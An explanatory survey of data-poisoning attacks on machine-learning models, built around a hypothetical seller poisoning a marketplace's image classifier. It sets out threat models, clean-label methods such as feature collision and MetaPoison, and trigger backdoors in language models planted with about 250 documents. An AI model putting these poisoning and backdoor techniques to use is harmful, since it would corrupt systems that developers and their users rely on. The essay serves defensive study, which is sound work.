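# Data poisoning by attackers who control only data collection: threat models, defences and real risk

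## What is data poisoning, and who is the attacker here?

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which someone deliberately adds or alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Evasion attacks instead alter the inputs that an already trained model receives in use. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Much of the later work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories.

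Gathering and labelling all training data in a controlled setting takes more time and money than many organisations have, so some take material from the internet or outside vendors (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*). Anyone who can put a file where a developer will collect it therefore has some influence over the finished model, though usually very little. How much damage can an attacker do with that influence if they have no say over the labels or the training and cannot change the model directly?

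### How training works

A classifier learns from examples. Each one pairs an input, say a photograph, with a label, the answer that somebody has decided is right for it ("dog", "parrot"). Inside the model are adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training is the search for parameters that make the average penalty small. With $N$ examples, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input and $y_i$ its label, the developer looks for

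$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is its prediction on input $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. "Arg min" means the parameter values that minimize the average loss, though in practice training a deep network only gets near the minimum.

Every example counts the same way in that average, whether the developer's staff took the photograph or a stranger uploaded it, so the search adjusts the parameters to fit both kinds.

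This calculation is one step in a longer process. The developer gathers data, labels it and sets part of it aside for testing. The developer then trains the model on the rest, starting either from random parameters (training from scratch) or from a model that somebody else has already trained (fine-tuning). Finally, the developer measures accuracy on the held-out part and deploys the model if the accuracy is high enough. This check covers only the kinds of input in the test set, so it can miss failures on other kinds.

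### What the attacker may want

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, for example, the attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail.

A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, imagine a retailer who wants a company's spam filter to discard a competitor's email. The retailer can add to the filter's training data just by emailing the company's employees.

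A backdoor makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern chosen by the attacker. In the first demonstration, in 2017, Gu and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that classified ordinary stop signs correctly but labelled those with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs.

Indiscriminate attacks lower the accuracy figures that a developer already watches, while targeted attacks and backdoors barely change them. Shafahi and colleagues ran their targeted attack 1,099 times on a classifier of dogs and fish, and test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. Indiscriminate attacks are also harder to carry out. Against deep networks, those that leave the labels correct have assumed an attacker who can alter a large part of the training set. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls that a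 very demanding setting and leaves open whether such attacks can seriously harm deep networks in practice. For someone who controls a few uploaded files, a targeted attack or a backdoor is the more realistic aim.

### Poisoning as two nested problems

All of these attacks fit one mathematical form. The developer solves the minimisation problem above. The attacker solves a second problem wrapped around it, because success depends on whatever parameters the developer ends up with. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper that introduced one such attack, traces the idea to earlier work, including that of Biggio and colleagues in 2012. Written generally, it is

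$$\max_{D_p\in\mathcal{C}}\ A\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(D_p)\in\arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{|D|+|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\,\cup\, D_p}\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big).$$

Here $D$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ is the set of poisons, and vertical bars denote the number of examples in a set. The developer combines the two sets without knowing which examples are poisons, then finds the parameters that minimise the average loss over the combined set. Those parameters depend on the poisons, so they are written $\theta^*(D_p)$.

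On the left, the attacker picks the poisons from $\mathcal{C}$, which contains every set of poisons the attacker can plant. For photographs, $\mathcal{C}$ usually limits the number of poisons, called the poison budget, and how far any pixel may move from its value in an ordinary picture. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) allows shifts of up to 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so that a person would still give the picture its original label.

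$A$ is the attacker's score, and it is the only part that changes with the aim:

- In an indiscriminate attack, $A$ is the model's average loss on clean inputs that it has not seen.
- In a targeted attack on an input $x_t$, with $y_{\text{adv}}$ as the false label that the attacker wants, $A = -\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_t),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)$. The score rises as the false answer becomes more likely.
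- In a backdoor attack, $A$ is the same quantity averaged over many inputs that contain the trigger.

For the last two, Cinà and colleagues add a term that rewards accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that performed badly overall would reveal the attack.

A toy case illustrates both levels. Suppose the "model" is a single number $\theta$, an estimate of some quantity, and the loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and each data point. The developer minimises the average loss by setting $\theta$ to the mean of the data. Suppose the clean points average 0 and the attacker adds $k$ points, none larger than 100, to bring the total to $n$. An attacker who wants the highest possible estimate sets every poison point to 100, and the developer's calculation then returns $\theta^* = 100k/n$. The attacker only needs to predict the result of that calculation, without interfering with it.

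Deep networks have no such formula. In principle, evaluating each candidate set of poisons requires a new training run. Using gradients to improve the poisons requires differentiating through that entire run, which Geiping and colleagues describe as intractable. Published attacks on deep networks rely on approximations.

### An attacker who can only post pictures

In a hypothetical example, an online marketplace wants software to catch listings for weapons. The company scrapes photographs of weapons and household objects from public web pages. Its own staff label every picture by hand, and its own engineers choose and train the model. A seller of banned knives wants the finished software to classify one particular product photograph as "kitchen tool" instead of flagging it. The seller has no contacts inside the company, so the only way to influence the software during development is to post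 photographs on pages that the scraper is likely to visit.

Researchers have had this situation in mind for some time. Shafahi and colleagues describe leaving poisons on the web and waiting for a bot to collect them, and *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) starts from the same scenario. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, uses the name "data collection attack" for poisoning that succeeds without inside access. The seller is accordingly a data-collection attacker, and the powers look like this:

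| Step | The seller can | The seller cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Posting | Choose the pictures, alter their pixels, decide how many to post and where | Make the company visit those pages |
| Scraping | Guess which sites the scraper favours | Alter or delete other people's pictures |
| Labelling | Affect a label through how the picture looks | Assign a label, or stop staff from discarding an odd picture |
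| Training | Do nothing | Set the architecture, the starting parameters or the order of the examples |
| Testing | Do nothing | Change the test or its result |
| Deployment | Upload listings like any other user | Alter the model |

The labelling step makes the seller's task hard. If the company used captions as labels, the seller could post the knife photograph itself with the caption "kitchen tool". Because staff do the labelling, they would mark that photograph "weapon", and the model would learn the correct label. Every poison therefore has to carry the label that an honest labeller would give it. This is called a clean-label attack. Such a picture can still mislead a deep network, because the network's internal calculations may be nearly the same for two photographs that look quite different to a person.

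A backdoor is useful only if someone can put the trigger into an input while the system is running. NIST treats control over those inputs as a separate capability from control over training data. The seller controls the inputs by uploading their own listings. A person trying to get past a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk may not have that control, and would then need a targeted attack that works on an unaltered face.

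### What the attacker controls and what the attacker knows

The table covers only what an attacker controls, which is separate from what the attacker knows. A seller who cannot change the training code may still know, or correctly guess, which network the company uses. Shafahi and colleagues observe that developers often build on a few classic networks that others have already trained on standard datasets, which makes a correct guess easier. An attack is called white-box if the attacker knows the victim model's details and black-box if the attacker does not, with a range of "gray-box" cases in between.

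Many published attacks that require little control assume a good deal of knowledge. The attacker in Shafahi and colleagues' paper knows the model and its parameters but has never seen the training data. Geiping and colleagues assume less. Their attacker knows the architecture but not the random starting parameters, the way training groups the examples, or the random crops and flips that developers commonly apply to pictures. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* goes further and assumes that the attacker cannot even query the victim's model, so the poisons have to work on unseen networks. The attacker usually trains a surrogate, or stand-in model, on similar data, crafts poisons that fool it, and hopes they also work on the victim's model.

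Poisoning attacks often fail when the victim uses a different network from the one the attacker studied. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) ran the same tests on several attacks using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. In the fine-tuning test, the strongest attack had an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result) of 85% when the victim built on the same network the attacker had studied. On networks with other architectures, the rate was 8.5%. Exact knowledge of the target also matters a lot. One attack's success rate fell from 92% to 7% when the researchers mirrored the target picture left to right. This wouldn't stop our seller, who chose the photograph, but it would be a serious problem for someone trying to get a particular car past a traffic camera.

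White-box results are thus a poor estimate of what an attacker without inside knowledge of the model could do. They remain useful as a worst case, and a developer would be unwise to rely on the attacker's ignorance. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* reports that Severi and colleagues planted a clean-label backdoor in malware detectors with only black-box access, by poisoning about 2% of the malware samples. According to Cinà and colleagues, a crude backdoor with a visible sticker needs almost no knowledge of the model, but in its original form it depends on false labels. It seems that an attacker who cannot write the labels must usually know or guess more about the model than one who can.

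### Counting the poisons

Researchers state a poison budget as either a count or a share of the training set, and the choice can make the same attack look serious or negligible. A seller who supplies 250 poisoned examples does the same amount of work whether they make up 0.5% of a training set of 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's, or 0.0005% of a set of 50 million.

Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples better predicts the damage depends on the attack. In the toy case, the share determines the damage. The same 250 poisoned points, each with a value of 100, move the mean by 0.5 in the smaller set but by only 0.0005 in the larger one, which has more clean points to offset them. A backdoor with a rare trigger may behave differently, because if no clean example contains the trigger, adding more clean examples does little to counteract what the model learned from the poisoned ones.

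*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model that would have meant roughly 155,000 documents of the same length, which made the attack seem far less practical than it turned out to be.

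The number of poisoned examples is not always the right measure of an attacker's budget. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% in their image experiments while changing the size of the training set, and success rates showed no consistent trend. They call the percentage "not a useful metric for comparisons" between attacks tested on datasets of different sizes. Their benchmark allows 25 poisons among 2,500 images for fine-tuning and 500 among 50,000 for training from scratch. Both are 1%, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally dangerous. A budget is most informative when researchers report both the number of poisons and the size of the dataset.

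Even then, the odds depend on the target, and for a seller with one knife to hide they would depend heavily on the photograph. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) reports 900 attacks on CIFAR-10 with the *Witches' Brew* method and a 1% budget. Each attack combined one picture of a plane with one false label and was repeated eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked in fewer than 40% of trials.

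## How do lifecycle threat models divide an attacker's powers?

The knife seller can do little except post pictures. Other people who might want the same result can do more, such as a contractor who labels the pictures, a company that trains models for hire, or someone who gives away trained networks. A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A lifecycle threat model arranges the attacker's powers by the steps a system goes through, from raw data to daily use. Several research groups have published lifecycle threat models, but they divide the steps so differently that the seller is a distinct attacker in some and part of a larger group in others.

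### Entry points, defenders and capabilities

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* sorts backdoor attacks by how the attacker gets in. It lists six entry points:

- Code poisoning: the attacker tampers with a software library that developers use for training.
- Outsourcing: a developer hires an outside service to train the model, and the service plants the backdoor.
- Pretrained models: the attacker publishes a network that other people build on.
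- Data collection: the attacker leaves poisons where a developer will gather them.
- Collaborative learning: the attacker is one of many participants who train a shared model.
- Post-deployment: the attacker alters a model that is already running.

The seller attacks through data collection, without inside access or control over training. A dishonest labeller does not clearly fit anywhere on the list.

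Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, instead divide the life of an image classifier into five stages according to what the defender controls. Before training, a stage they call "pre-training", the defender controls the data and the architecture. During training, the defender controls the whole procedure. After training, the defender has only a finished model that may contain a backdoor, and perhaps a small set of clean data. At deployment, the defender has to protect the parameters of a model running on a device. At inference, when the model is in use, the defender controls only the incoming inputs.

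The marketplace could defend against a single backdoor from the seller at four of those five stages: it could look for the poisons in its data, train in a way that resists them, inspect or repair the finished model, or reject listings that contain the trigger. Dividing defences by stage is useful to the marketplace, but it doesn't help much in telling attackers apart, because a dishonest labeller and a stranger with a web page both leave the defender with a poisoned dataset.

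*Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024) gives labelling its own stage. Its stages are collection, cleaning, labelling, feature engineering (turning the data into the form the model takes in), training and evaluation, and inference. The paper points out that cleaning can do damage by discarding useful data, which suggests that an attacker might try to make the developer's filter throw out honest pictures.

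*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes an attack that shows why the finer division matters. Image classifiers usually take pictures of one fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the developer's software shrinks larger ones. An attacker can make a large picture that looks like a sheep at full size but like a wolf after the software shrinks it. Staff correctly label the large picture "sheep", and the network then trains on a wolf with that label. The attacker has produced a false label without controlling the labelling, because the picture changed after staff labelled it.

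*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, combines the stage of the attack with a list of capabilities. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) still list this edition. For predictive systems such as classifiers, the list has six items. Five are powers: control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs it receives in use and the source code, plus the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that prevents the attacker from choosing the labels of the poisons.

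Vassilev and colleagues call this a realistic threat model and give malware detection as an example. Anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects suspicious software, and antivirus signatures or another outside method then supplies the label. This model comes closest to the position of the seller, who controls some of the training data but not its labels.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) divides a language model's lifecycle into eight stages: data collection, pretraining (the first and largest round of training, on huge amounts of text), post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. It also describes seven types of attacker. One, the "corpus/data adversary", can influence pretraining text, example answers for later training,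 people's ratings of answers, or evaluation data. A blogger and a paid rater of chatbot answers are therefore the same type of attacker in this scheme, though the blogger writes whole documents and the rater only judges answers.

### Disagreements over names

Some of the disagreement is about terminology, but it affects what one can conclude. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* defines a poisoning attack as one that lowers a model's overall accuracy, and classifies backdoors separately, even when the attacker plants them by poisoning data. Vassilev and colleagues count indiscriminate attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors as poisoning.

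The dog-and-fish attack by Shafahi and colleagues needs no trigger. The review still classifies it as a backdoor, while Vassilev and colleagues classify it as targeted poisoning. Whether a backdoor attack requires control over the model's inputs during use therefore depends on the definition.

Some classifications also confuse what an attacker knows with what an attacker controls. Luqman and colleagues class label flipping (giving training examples false labels) as a white-box attack and Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision as a black-box one. But Vassilev and colleagues describe label flipping as a simple black-box strategy, and Shafahi and colleagues' attacker knew the victim's parameters. Someone who relied on Luqman and colleagues' classification would conclude that a labelling worker needs to know the network and the seller doesn't, which is nearly the reverse of the truth.

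Each scheme also has gaps. Wu and colleagues cover backdoors, parameter tampering and evasion, so their framework omits indiscriminate attacks. Luqman and colleagues' lifecycle has no step for adopting a network that somebody else trained, although they discuss that practice elsewhere in their survey. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's scheme is the broadest, but it distinguishes least between the different people who supply data.

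### Who holds which power

The table below compares the schemes by the people involved. It assumes an ordinary classifier and a developer who gets labels independently of whoever supplied the inputs. "Weights" are the model's parameters. A federated participant is someone whose device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server, which combines them with changes from other devices.

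| Attacker | Training inputs | Labels | Training code | Weights | Inputs at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web contributor | Own uploads | No | No | No | Only as a user |
| Labelling worker | No | Those in their batch | No | No | Only as a user |
| Dataset publisher | The whole dataset | The whole dataset, unless the developer relabels it | No | No | Only as a user |
| Outsourced trainer | Any | Any | Yes | Yes | Only as a user |
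| Library author | Through the code | Through the code | Yes | Through the code | Only as a user |
| Model supplier | For the original model | For the original model | For the original model | Yes, until the customer retrains them | Only as a user |
| Federated participant | Own data | Own data | On own device | Through the changes sent to the server | On own device |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. People who help build a system usually can't choose its later inputs, so even an outsourced trainer needs someone to present the trigger.

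### What each power adds

Control over labels makes targeted attacks easy. A labelling worker at the marketplace could mark the knife photograph "kitchen tool" without knowing anything about the network. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker who controls labels can insert several examples with the false label, and the model will learn it. Research on targeted poisoning therefore mostly assumes that the attacker cannot control labels.

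Controlling only the labels is less useful for planting a backdoor, because the worker cannot add a trigger to the pictures. The worker would have to choose a trigger that some pictures already contain. This may be possible, since Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition.

A second labeller can catch false labels, though, such as "kitchen tool" on the knife photograph. The same check would not catch the seller's poisons, because their labels are correct. However, Vassilev and colleagues report that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons than those with false labels.

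A dataset publisher controls both inputs and labels and can decide what share of the examples are poisoned. The developer can still inspect every example, but the accuracy test is less trustworthy if the publisher also supplied the test examples.

An outsourced trainer can go beyond the data and change what the training optimises. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes attackers who put their own aims into the loss function. In simplified form, the trainer minimises

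$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{evasion}}.$$

$L_{\text{main}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. $L_{\text{backdoor}}$ is small when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on inputs with the trigger, and $L_{\text{evasion}}$ is small when the model passes a known defence's test. The two $\lambda$s set the weights of the backdoor and evasion terms. The seller can change some of the data used to compute $L_{\text{main}}$ but cannot add the other two terms.

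As a result, the attack success rate is usually close to 100%. The customer's own copy of the data is clean, so searching it for poisons turns up nothing. The customer also can't use defences that modify training, because someone else does the training. The customer can only inspect the finished model or watch its inputs, and people who outsource training often do so because they lack the expertise or computing power to do much themselves.

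A library author needs less access and may reach more people. In an attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which the same review covers, altered code in the loss calculation creates inputs with triggers from whatever data the developer is using. The attacker never sees the data or the architecture. The poisoned inputs exist only during training, so a developer with a clean dataset still ends up with a backdoored model. Checking the code is a poor remedy because the part that computes the loss may run to tens of thousands of lines.

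A model supplier starts with full control over the weights and later loses some of it to the customer. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* describes an attack on face recognition by Yao and colleagues, who tied a trigger to a person the published model did not yet recognise. The backdoor became active once a customer added that person as a category. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for a trigger for each of a model's possible answers, did not detect the backdoor in the published model because that person was not yet a possible answer. But the trigger took effect at the 14th of 16 layers, so the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero if the customer retrained the network from an earlier layer, such as the 10th.

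The server in federated learning has no access to the participants' data, so it cannot search that data for poisons. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, one malicious participant in a single round gave the shared model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time immediately afterwards. The backdoor faded as honest participants continued training, but it persisted when the attacker controlled up to 1% of participants.

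Some servers combine the participants' changes using rules meant to discount outliers. Vassilev and colleagues report that a motivated attacker can get past these rules by including them in the calculation that produces the malicious change. Lowering the shared model's overall accuracy is harder and usually takes a large percentage of the participants.

Tampering with a running model defeats every check a developer makes before release. One study in the review found that flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million in an image classifier's weights would install a backdoor, although the study did not include the physical step of flipping them in memory. The attacker must get onto the machine that runs the model, which is a conventional break-in and far beyond the seller's powers.

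The seller is weaker than all these attackers and also has to give the defender the poisoned data. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* treats inspecting the data before training as a defence against data-collection attacks only, because attackers who come in at other stages are very unlikely to show the defender their poisons. The marketplace has the seller's pictures, controls its own training, and can test the model however it likes, but it may not be able to recognise the poisons.

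An attacker who controls only data collection has few powers but, according to the review, a wide range of potential victims, because many developers take training data from public sources. An outsourced trainer has much more control, but only over its own customers' models.

### When the text supplies its own label

The table gives the web contributor no control over labels. For a language model that is wrong.

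Such a model learns by predicting the next word. (In practice it predicts fragments of words, which makes no difference here.) For a text with words $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the word that actually came next. Every term in the sum is a training example like those of the classifier. The input is the words so far, and the label is the next word. Nobody looks at the input and decides on a label, because the label is already on the page. Whoever wrote the page wrote both.

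With photographs, the knife seller could use only poisons $(x,y)$ in which $y=h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the label an honest labeller would give $x$. Text needs no labeller, so this restriction doesn't apply. If the seller writes "the Kestrel folding knife is a kitchen tool" on a hundred web pages, "kitchen tool" is by definition the correct answer for those pages. The same is true for models that learn by filling in hidden words or hidden patches of a picture. In all these cases, called self-supervised training, collecting the data also determines its labels.

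Every such poison is technically clean-label, since an honest procedure would also copy the next word from the page. But the attacker has complete control over the label, so the term no longer separates weak attackers from strong ones. Vassilev and colleagues define the label limit for supervised learning only. Their index of attacks on predictive systems includes clean-label poisoning and clean-label backdoors, while their index for generative systems lists data poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors, with no clean-label version of any of them.

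Developers filter their text, which limits the attacker, but a filter is a weaker check than a labeller. The marketplace's staff can give the knife photograph the right label, and the model then learns something true from it. A filter can only keep a page or drop it, and the model learns from every word on a page that is kept.

Other people's writing limits the attacker more. Suppose a certain run of words appears $n$ times in the training text, and in $k$ of those cases the attacker wrote what follows, always the same word. Suppose also that honest writers never continue with that word. If the model gives it probability $p$, the loss from these places is smallest when $p$ minimises

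$$-k\log p-(n-k)\log(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k/p=(n-k)/(1-p)$, so $p=k/n$. If only the attacker's 250 pages contain a phrase, then $k=n$ and the best prediction gives the attacker's word a probability of 100%. If honest writers also use the phrase 24,750 times but continue it differently, that probability falls to 1%. A real network shares its parameters across many contexts, so this is only a rough guide to how much a rare trigger helps the attacker.

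Instruction tuning is a later round of training, in which a language model learns from prompts paired with good answers. Someone who publishes a collection of such pairs controls both the inputs and the labels, just as a dataset publisher does. But if a company takes the prompts from its users and pays staff to write the answers, the users control the inputs and the staff control the labels. Who has which power therefore depends on where the answers came from, and the name of the training stage is not enough to determine it.

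Similarly, a model that learns to match pictures with text from the web takes its captions from whoever posted the pictures, so the seller would control the label as well as the input. The developer could discard pairs that seem badly matched or write new captions, but only new captions would end the seller's control over the label.

A user who asks a chatbot a question and then rates the answer as good or bad supplies the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer. This user has a web contributor's access and part of a labelling worker's power. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang place ratings under the same adversary as web text, but they describe that adversary without mentioning that a malicious rater can only approve or reject what the model produces.

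Even in classification, the labeller may not be a person. In semi-supervised learning, only a small part of the data has labels, and common methods use the model's own predictions to label the rest during training. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted attacks that poison a small fraction of the unlabelled examples. The attacker doesn't set any labels and no honest labeller sees the poisoned examples, so the attack has to work through errors in the labels the model predicts.

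The last column of the table is also less clear-cut for language models. Many systems now look up web pages while answering a question and add the text to the prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the person who controls such pages as a separate attacker, an "external-content adversary", though they add that one attacker may fit several of their descriptions. Someone who controls a web page could therefore use it to poison the training text and later to deliver the trigger to the finished model, without ever being its user.

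An attacker who controls only data collection can now sometimes affect testing too. The marketplace kept its test pictures private, but many tests for language models are public. If someone posts the questions and answers where a scraper will find them, the model may memorise them and score better than it should.

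## How can correctly labelled data mislead a model?

Even if the marketplace's staff label every picture correctly, the knife seller can post pictures of real kitchen tools and hope that the model extends their label to the knife.

Correctly labelled data can mislead even a simple nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the classifier reduces every picture to a single number. The kitchen tools in the training set lie at 2.0 and below, and the weapons at 4.2 and above. The seller's knife photograph, which is not in the training set, lies at 3.7. The nearest weapon is 0.5 away and the nearest kitchen tool is 1.7 away, so the classifier labels the knife "weapon". The seller then posts a picture of a vegetable peeler that lies at 3.8, and staff correctly label it "kitchen tool". Once the peeler is in the training set, it is the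 closest example to the knife, at a distance of 0.1, so the classifier labels the knife "kitchen tool".

The side effects are small. Before the attack, the model's answer switched from "kitchen tool" to "weapon" at 3.1, halfway between 2.0 and 4.2. Afterwards it switches at 4.0, halfway between 3.8 and 4.2. Only pictures between 3.1 and 4.0 get a different answer, so measured accuracy hardly changes if the developer's test set has few of them.

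The seller has to get a peeler to 3.8, which is difficult because every other kitchen tool lies at 2.0 or below. Deep networks turn each picture into a feature representation, the vector of numbers from which the last layer makes its decision, and two pictures that look quite different can have nearly the same vector. If the classifier compared raw pixels instead, the peeler would need almost the same pixels as the knife, and staff would see a knife.

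### Feature collision

The dog-and-fish attack by Shafahi and colleagues searches for such a picture. The attacker picks a target $t$, the picture that the model should get wrong, and a base $b$, an ordinary picture from the class that the attacker wants as the answer. With $\phi(x)$ for the feature representation of $x$, the poison is

$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2.$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base in pixels, weighted by $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the poison looking like a peeler but may leave it far from the knife in feature space, while a small $\beta$ brings it close to the knife but may change the picture enough for staff to notice. The search starts from the base and makes many small changes, each time moving towards the target's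 features and then pulling the picture back towards the base.

The attack works best when the developer retrains only the last layer of a finished network. The function $\phi$ then stays fixed, so an attacker who knows the network can work out where the poison will lie in feature space. The last layer separates the classes with a flat boundary in that space. In the dog-and-fish experiment, a single poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, enough to put the target on the wrong side. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had a 57% success rate on the same task.

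The attack's 100% success rate depended heavily on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and the training set had only 1,801 pictures, so the layer could fit every example exactly, even a very odd one. Shafahi and colleagues point out that 100% success is not generally possible. With many more examples than weights, the last layer might misclassify the poison, and the attack would then fail.

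Retraining the whole network is a bigger obstacle to the attack because it changes $\phi$. The same researchers put a single poisoned frog into CIFAR-10 to get a plane classified as a frog, but the attack failed. Learning the poison's correct label in effect repaired the flaw that the attack relied on, by adjusting the early layers until the poison was back among the other frogs and the plane stayed with the planes.

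To overcome this, the researchers made about 50 poisoned images from different base pictures and blended the target into each at up to 30% opacity. This made it harder for the network to separate the target from all of the poisoned images at once. About 60% of attacks meant to make the network classify a bird as a dog succeeded. For planes and frogs, the rate was 53% with randomly chosen target planes and 70% with the planes that the network classified with the least confidence. A seller with several photographs of the same knife would therefore have a better chance with the least typical one.

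### Surrounding the target

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network doesn't know $\phi$ either, so poisons that collide with the target in a surrogate network may be some distance from it in the victim's. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* also points out that if the last layer is linear, even the training example closest to the target may not determine how the target is classified.

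If the peeler lands at 3.6 on the number line instead of 3.8, it is still the knife's nearest neighbour. But a classifier that splits the line at a single threshold could put it at 3.65 and label the knife and every training example correctly.

The paper's alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisons. Let their feature representations be $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k$, and suppose that the target's is a weighted average of them:

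$$\phi(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\phi_j,\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1.$$

A linear classifier computes a score $w\cdot\phi+v$ and answers "kitchen tool" if the score is positive. Because the weights $c_j$ add up to 1, the target's score is

$$w\cdot\phi(t)+v=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,(w\cdot\phi_j+v).$$

If the target is a weighted average of the poisons, any linear classifier that gives every poison a positive score must also give the target one. A linear classifier that labels all the poisons correctly therefore gets the target wrong. For example, if the poisons are at 3.4 and 4.0 on the number line and the knife is at 3.7, no threshold can put both poisons on the "kitchen tool" side and leave the knife out. If the target is not a weighted average of the poisons, some linear classifier labels all the poisons correctly and still gets the target right.

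With this arrangement, the attack may still work if an unknown network places the target anywhere inside the region that the poisons enclose, or slightly outside it. The poisons can also stay further from the target, so they resemble it less. When the researchers made pictures of hooks collide with a picture of a fish, parts of the fish showed up in the hook pictures, but surrounding the fish instead left almost no visible trace of it. In more than 50% of trials, poisons built against several surrogates at once fooled networks that the researchers had not used to build them, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

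### Aiming at the training run

Both of these attacks rely on features a model has already learned. A model trained from scratch starts with none, so the poisons have no features to collide with. Two later attacks target the training process instead.

*MetaPoison* goes back to the two nested problems. Following an entire training run is out of reach, so the attacker simulates only two steps of it. If $\theta_0$ is a surrogate's current parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size and $L$ is the training loss with the poisons included, the steps are

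$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla L(\theta_1).$$

The attacker measures how strongly the network at $\theta_2$ favours the false answer for the target, and changes the poisons to increase it. Poisons made for one network at one stage of training tend to work only on that network at that stage. The attack therefore averages over 24 surrogates at different stages of training and regularly restarts them from new random parameters.

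In a fine-tuning test modelled on the one by Shafahi and colleagues, this attack reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 pictures, without adding a faint copy of the target to the poisons. The poisons weren't near the target in feature space, so they moved it across the boundary in some other way. When the victim trained from scratch and the attacker could poison 1% of the data, success ranged from 40% to 90% depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never worked in that setting. The researchers also uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its networks and training methods from customers. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

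The attacks described so far need pictures from the class that the attacker wants as the answer. *MetaPoison* also tested a variant that alters pictures from the target's own class, so that the model no longer places the target in that class. This would suit a seller, who could post only knives, all correctly labelled "weapon", and cause a different knife to pass as something else. The variant worked in 100% of trials with birds and 95% with planes, counting any wrong answer as a success. But the trials altered 10% of the training pictures, which in CIFAR-10 is 5,000, the size of an entire class, and no ordinary seller supplies every picture of a knife.

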